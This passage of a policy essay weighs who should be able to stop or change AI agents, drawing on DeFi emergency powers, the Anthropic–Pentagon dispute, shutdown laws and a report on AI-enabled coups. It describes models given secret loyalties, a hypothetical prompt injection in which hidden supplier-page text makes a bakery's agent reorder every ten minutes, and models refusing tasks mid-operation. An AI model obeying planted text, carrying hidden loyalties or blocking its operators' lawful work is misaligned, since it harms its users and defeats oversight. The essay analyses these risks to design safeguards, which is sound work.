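The table compares five possible holders. The entries are rough judgments, and a well-run small firm may do better than a careless large one.

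| Holder | Speed | Knowledge | Independence | Accountability | Resistance to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Seconds to hours | Knows the model and sees patterns across customers | Low, since it sells the model and may compete with its users | Contracts, regulators, bad publicity | Well guarded, but a very valuable target |
| Deployer | Minutes, in working hours | Knows what the agent should be doing | Low, since it profits from the agent | Pays for many of its own mistakes | Weaker security, but less to gain |
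| User | At once, if watching | Knows the task | Depends on the employer | Answers to the deployer | Easy to deceive |
| Government | Usually days, sometimes hours | May have secret intelligence, but rarely knows the particular agent | Mixed, since it may also be a customer | Courts and elections | Hard for thieves, easier for whoever is in office |
| Independent or elected council | An hour or more | Depends on its members | High, if different people pay them | Removal or re-election | A thief must fool several members, but large voters may choose them |

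Several holders can also share a power. They will make fewer mistakes if all must agree than if any one can act alone, but they may act too late. So it makes sense to let any one of them stop an agent but to require agreement for changes. Elem and Talmon reach a similar view about DeFi. They think projects fail by using votes to contain a theft, when votes are better suited to recovery.

### Why providers want to keep control

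Providers know the most about their models and can see problems that no customer can. If a thousand bakeries' agents start buying from the same fake supplier, each manager sees one odd invoice, while the provider may see a pattern. It can then fix the fault for all the bakeries.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude adds a safety argument. Training is imperfect, so a model might end up with bad values without anyone, including the model, realizing it. Someone must be able to correct it, and for now that requires access to the model and the skill to retrain it, both of which a deployer who rents the model lacks.

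This is a strong argument for giving providers some power to change models, but it doesn't justify secret changes or letting one employee make changes alone. It also gives the provider no special claim to an agent's money, since knowing how a model works doesn't help much in deciding who owns a payment.

### The fear of concentrated control

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns about the same power that providers want to keep. People who seize a country have always needed help from others, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group might no longer need their consent.

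The report describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model. That model might pass its tests, spread through government and industry, and help build successors with the same loyalty. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for planning, persuasion or cyberattacks.

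Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want rules against such uses that also bind company heads and government officials, audits for secret loyalties, and wider access to powerful systems. A person who can quietly change a model that millions of agents use can misuse it on a scale that no deployer could, but the three don't argue that nobody should be able to correct a model.

These are scenarios, and nobody has yet carried out a coup in this way. The unauthorized change to Grok's instructions was far less serious, but it showed how a change could get past a company's controls. People who think a badly trained model is the greater danger will want the provider to be able to act freely, while those who fear the people in charge will want more checks, even if those checks delay a repair.

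The two sides should find it easier to agree on a power to stop agents. That power can't make agents serve a dictator, although someone could use it to disable an opponent's agents while leaving their own running. Delay is better suited to changes. A provider could stop a faulty model immediately, then need approval from people outside the team before releasing a new version. Customers would lose some service in the meantime, and a provider under commercial pressure would be tempted to call every update urgent.

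### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments can argue that they, unlike companies, answer to voters. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, made this argument in a dispute with Anthropic. The department had begun using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy prohibited autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the company refused to remove those limits. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designation under each law in a separate case (Anthropic, 2026).

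Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, quoted by WFMD, said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses of a system that missions depend on. A commander planning an operation has good reason to worry about this control, even if the supplier has never interfered.

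Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the court it had no visibility into Claude, and no technical ability or "kill switch" to shut it down, once the Pentagon had deployed it. The Pentagon could also test models before deployment. Anthropic defended its limits by saying that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

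Both sides could be right about the risk of interruption. Anthropic may be unable to stop a model on a classified network, but the model may still refuse a task because of how Anthropic trained it. So a provider that shapes a model's behavior before delivery can cause an interruption later without intervening at the time. Testing would reveal some of these refusals, though probably not all. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

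Courts have disagreed about the two designations. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim.

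Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In November, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

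Whatever the courts decide, an army has a reasonable claim to run its own copy of a model that no supplier can switch off remotely, which makes it a deployer with unusually strong rights. It is less clear that a government should have the same control over everyone else's agents. In this dispute, the government was a customer unhappy with a supplier's terms, and it could also exclude that supplier from military contracts. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. A government that could also stop any agent would have another way to pressure a company during negotiations, even if it did not intend to use that power.

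### Laws that require an off switch

In 2024, California's legislature tried to require a shutdown power through a bill, SB 1047, covering models that cost more than US$100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly halt the training, the model and any versions under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to describe when it would use this ability and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

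Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in risky settings. The bill would have left the switch with the developer, so it wouldn't have reduced AI companies' power much. It also wouldn't have covered copies outside their control. For the bakery, shutting down a whole model would have been far too blunt a response to one agent buying too much flour.

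The main state laws that followed rely on disclosure instead. Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December. Both require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither requires an off switch. The EU's AI Act requires one for high-risk systems, though lawmakers have postponed that rule.

Governments may already be able to shut down an AI model without a shutdown law. In June 2026, a US government national security order made Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks. A good shutdown law might therefore be most useful for limiting this power, by specifying who can issue an order, what evidence they need, how narrow the order must be and when it ends. Anthropic asked for this kind of process at the time. It had an obvious interest in these limits, but its customers would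 benefit too.

### Agents that nobody can overrule

Some developers of the "self-sovereign" agents described earlier would rather have no override at all. If there is no override key, nobody can steal it, or threaten, bribe or sue its holder into using it. This is a serious argument, given that thieves emptied Drift by using its own emergency powers.

Having no override works best for agents that hold little money and can't do much harm. If an agent has US$200 to pay for file storage, its users may sensibly prefer to risk losing that sum than to trust a stranger with an override. The case for an override is stronger when an agent holds more money. Elem and Talmon note that Euler Finance, a lending program, had no immediate administrator override when an attacker took US$197 million in March 2023. Its team had to recover the money by pressuring the thief in negotiations, which is an unreliable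 method.

An agent can also harm people who never chose to use it, such as the victims of fraudulent invoices it sends. Unlike users, who may accept that nobody can rescue their deposits, these people never agreed to any risk. I think this is a good reason to insist that somebody can stop an agent, even if nobody can change it or take its money.

Stopping an agent needn't depend on its creator. A contract could let outsiders halt the agent's payments by proving a fault that a program can check, such as two payments for the same invoice. But competitors might try to trigger the halt without good reason. According to Elem and Talmon, the risk of malicious triggering was one difficulty with MakerDAO's emergency shutdown, which its developers have since abandoned.

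### What emergency powers can teach

Political theorists studied who should control emergency powers long before AI agents existed. *The law of the exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) uses the Roman dictatorship as a model. After the Senate recognized an emergency, the consuls named a dictator, who had to step down within six months. The dictator was supposed to preserve the existing constitution, not write a new one. Two safeguards follow from this model: whoever declares an emergency should not gain the powers, and the powers should expire.

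Elem and Talmon add principles from Polish law, under which emergency powers are a last resort, must be proportionate, can't be merely implied, and must aim at restoring normal conditions. The requirement to restore normal conditions is useful for AI. In an emergency, a provider could be allowed to put back the last approved version of a model but not to release a new one. The provider would then have little reason to declare an emergency just to get a change through.

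Having one party declare an emergency and another use the emergency powers is harder when a response is needed within minutes. Rome had time to convene its Senate, but a purchasing agent can empty an account before anyone can reach a committee. The separation can be looser for stopping an agent, because the person who stops it gains little by doing so. It should be strict for changing an agent or taking its money, because the override holder has more to gain and delay usually does less harm once the agent has stopped.

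If a pause ends automatically after a day, the agent may resume the fraud. It would be better if someone else then had the right to keep it stopped. For instance, a provider could stop the bakery's agent for 24 hours, after which the manager would decide whether to restart it.

One objection to all such safeguards is that nobody can restrain the person handling a crisis. *The Bound Executive* (2021) examines how countries responded to the 2020 pandemic and argues that governments were more constrained than this theory predicts. That is encouraging, but the pandemic lasted long enough for courts and legislatures to catch up, and a crisis caused by an AI agent may be over within hours.

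### An expiry date in practice

The council of the name service ENS can only cancel malicious proposals, and that power was due to expire on July 24, 2026. avsa.eth, in *[EP 6.49] [Executable] Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)*, proposed extending it by two years and adding a function for later extensions. Only a DAO vote could use that function, so the council could not extend its own power.

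The renewal failed, with 1.14 million votes for and 3.86 million against, according to ENS DAO's *[6.48][Executable] Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)* (2026). The Defiant's *ENS Community Member Proposes Dissolving DAO After Founder Blocks Security Council Renewal* reports that the founder, Nick Johnson, cast the deciding votes, and quotes a delegate who thought the DAO "has been captured". Within weeks Johnson filed a proposal to install a newly elected council (The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council*). The DAO approved it, and ENS says the new council needs five of its eight members to cancel a proposal, up from four.

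The expiry date stopped the old council from carrying on automatically, but it also gave a large voter a chance to block one council and propose the next. That is awkward for a body meant to protect the DAO from people who win votes with bad intentions. Johnson may have had good reasons for preferring an election, and the members may be entirely independent of him, but a power that expires still needs a safe renewal process.

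### Why StakeWise's team wanted to give up its power

StakeWise's power over its tokens had no expiry date, but its team asked to give it up. Parallel's *MIR-48┃Add osETH as PAR collateral on Ethereum* describes the committee behind that power as a safeguard that rejects malicious transactions. The committee had seven members, only one of them from StakeWise's team, and needed four signatures. The same document discloses that the DAO's multisig could change how tokens are created and destroyed, though a casual reader could easily have missed what that meant.

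On November 3, 2025, the committee used it against the thief who had robbed Balancer. DL News' *Balancer hacker loses $20m after StakeWise uses loophole to take back funds* describes the steps:

1. The signers gave the DAO's wallet temporary control over two tokens, osETH and osGNO.
2. They destroyed the tokens in the thief's wallet and created the same number in wallets belonging to the DAO.
3. They revoked the temporary control.
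4. StakeWise promised to return the tokens to users in proportion to their balances before the theft.

The committee recognized the emergency, gave itself the power and decided when to stop, so it broke the rule about separate declaration. It also recovered US$20.7 million, which it might not have done if it had waited for a vote. StakeWise said this was the first use of the committee's emergency powers and that it would be right to "make it the last".

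The team then proposed to give up ownership of the token contracts. StakeWise's *[SWIP-37] Renounce osETH & osGNO Token Contract Ownership From the DAO Address* explains that combining DAO ownership with an emergency committee invited attacks, including social engineering. The committee would keep its power to block malicious transactions but lose its power over users' tokens. That power ends only when the DAO's wallet calls `renounceOwnership` on each contract, so a cautious user would check who owns the contracts now.

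If StakeWise gave up the power, it could no longer authorize new programs to create osETH, which would limit what it can build. It wanted to delay the change for osGNO until it had launched another product. StakeWise would also be unable to rescue the victims of another theft like Balancer's.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely a theft is and how likely a thief is to take control of the committee. Suppose a theft happens once in 20 years and the committee can recover US$20 million (both numbers are invented). The power is then worth US$1 million a year. If users hold US$400 million in the token, a 0.25% yearly chance that a thief takes control of the committee and steals everything would cancel out that benefit. Nobody can estimate a chance that small with any confidence, so it's understandable that StakeWise preferred to remove the power.

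StakeWise proposed to give up only the ability to take people's property, and to keep the ability to stop something harmful. Its example applies best to AI providers' power to take property. A provider could show customers that it has no key to an agent's wallet, and would lose little by doing so. Giving up the power to change a model would be harder, because the provider will need to repair faults and customers have no public ledger on which to check that the power is gone.

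### Fraudulent orders on a Sunday

To compare these arrangements, suppose thieves break into the website of one of the bakery's approved flour suppliers on Saturday night. They replace the supplier's bank details and add hidden text telling purchasing agents to reorder every ten minutes. The bakery's agent places its first order at 6:00 on Sunday morning, for US$480, just under its limit. The account contains US$20,000, enough for 41 orders, and the last would go through at 12:40 p.m.

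The table shows what might happen if only one party could stop the agent. The times are guesses, except for the council's 90-minute response after hearing of the problem, which matches the slower end of the usual range for DeFi committees.

| Who can stop the agent | When they act | Money lost | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 7:00, after seeing the hidden text in many customers' requests | US$2,880 | The software maker, and perhaps the bakery through it |
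| Software maker | 8:00, after another bakery complains | US$5,760 | The bakery |
| Manager, as user and for the deployer | 9:00, after checking a phone | US$8,640 | A genuine supplier whose order the manager cancels |
| Elected council | 10:00, after a report at 8:30 | US$11,520 | The bakery, if the council has an appeals process |
| Government | Monday at the earliest | US$19,680 | The bakery or the provider, in court |
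| Nobody | Never | US$19,680 | Nobody, since there is no decision to challenge |

The provider is best placed to catch this fraud because the same trick affects many bakeries. If the thieves had targeted only this one, the provider would probably have noticed nothing, and the manager would have had the best chance of catching it. It's hard to know in advance which kind of fraud will occur, so both the provider and the manager should be able to stop the agent.

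A simple limit would be faster than either of them. If the bakery's bank declines anything over US$1,500 a day, the fourth order fails at 6:30 and the loss is US$1,440. The remaining decisions could then go to different people:

1. The failed payment pauses the agent and sends the manager a message. The software maker and the provider can also pause it if they see the fraud first.
2. The manager checks the orders and decides whether to restart the agent. A pause by the provider lasts 24 hours unless it explains in writing why other people would be at risk.
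3. The provider can block the supplier's page for all its customers at once. Changing the model itself takes approval from two employees in different teams and an entry in a log that customers can check.
4. The bakery asks its bank to recover the US$1,440. If the bank can't, the bakery goes to court, and no AI company gets the power to take the money back.

The cap will sometimes delay legitimate orders. Before a holiday, the bakery may need US$3,000 of flour on a Sunday, and the order will wait until the manager wakes up. If that happens four times a year and costs US$100 each time, the cap costs US$400 a year. It would save US$18,240 in a fraud that nobody else stopped, so it is worthwhile if the yearly chance of such a fraud is above about 2.2%.

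This arrangement assumes that the bakery is honest. If the manager were using the agent to order flour without ever paying for it, the manager should not be able to restart it. The provider would need to keep the agent off for longer than a day to protect the suppliers, and the manager would need a way to appeal if the accusation was false. An independent council could not watch millions of agents around the clock, but it might be useful for hearing appeals and checking whether a provider was stopping some customers more readily than others.
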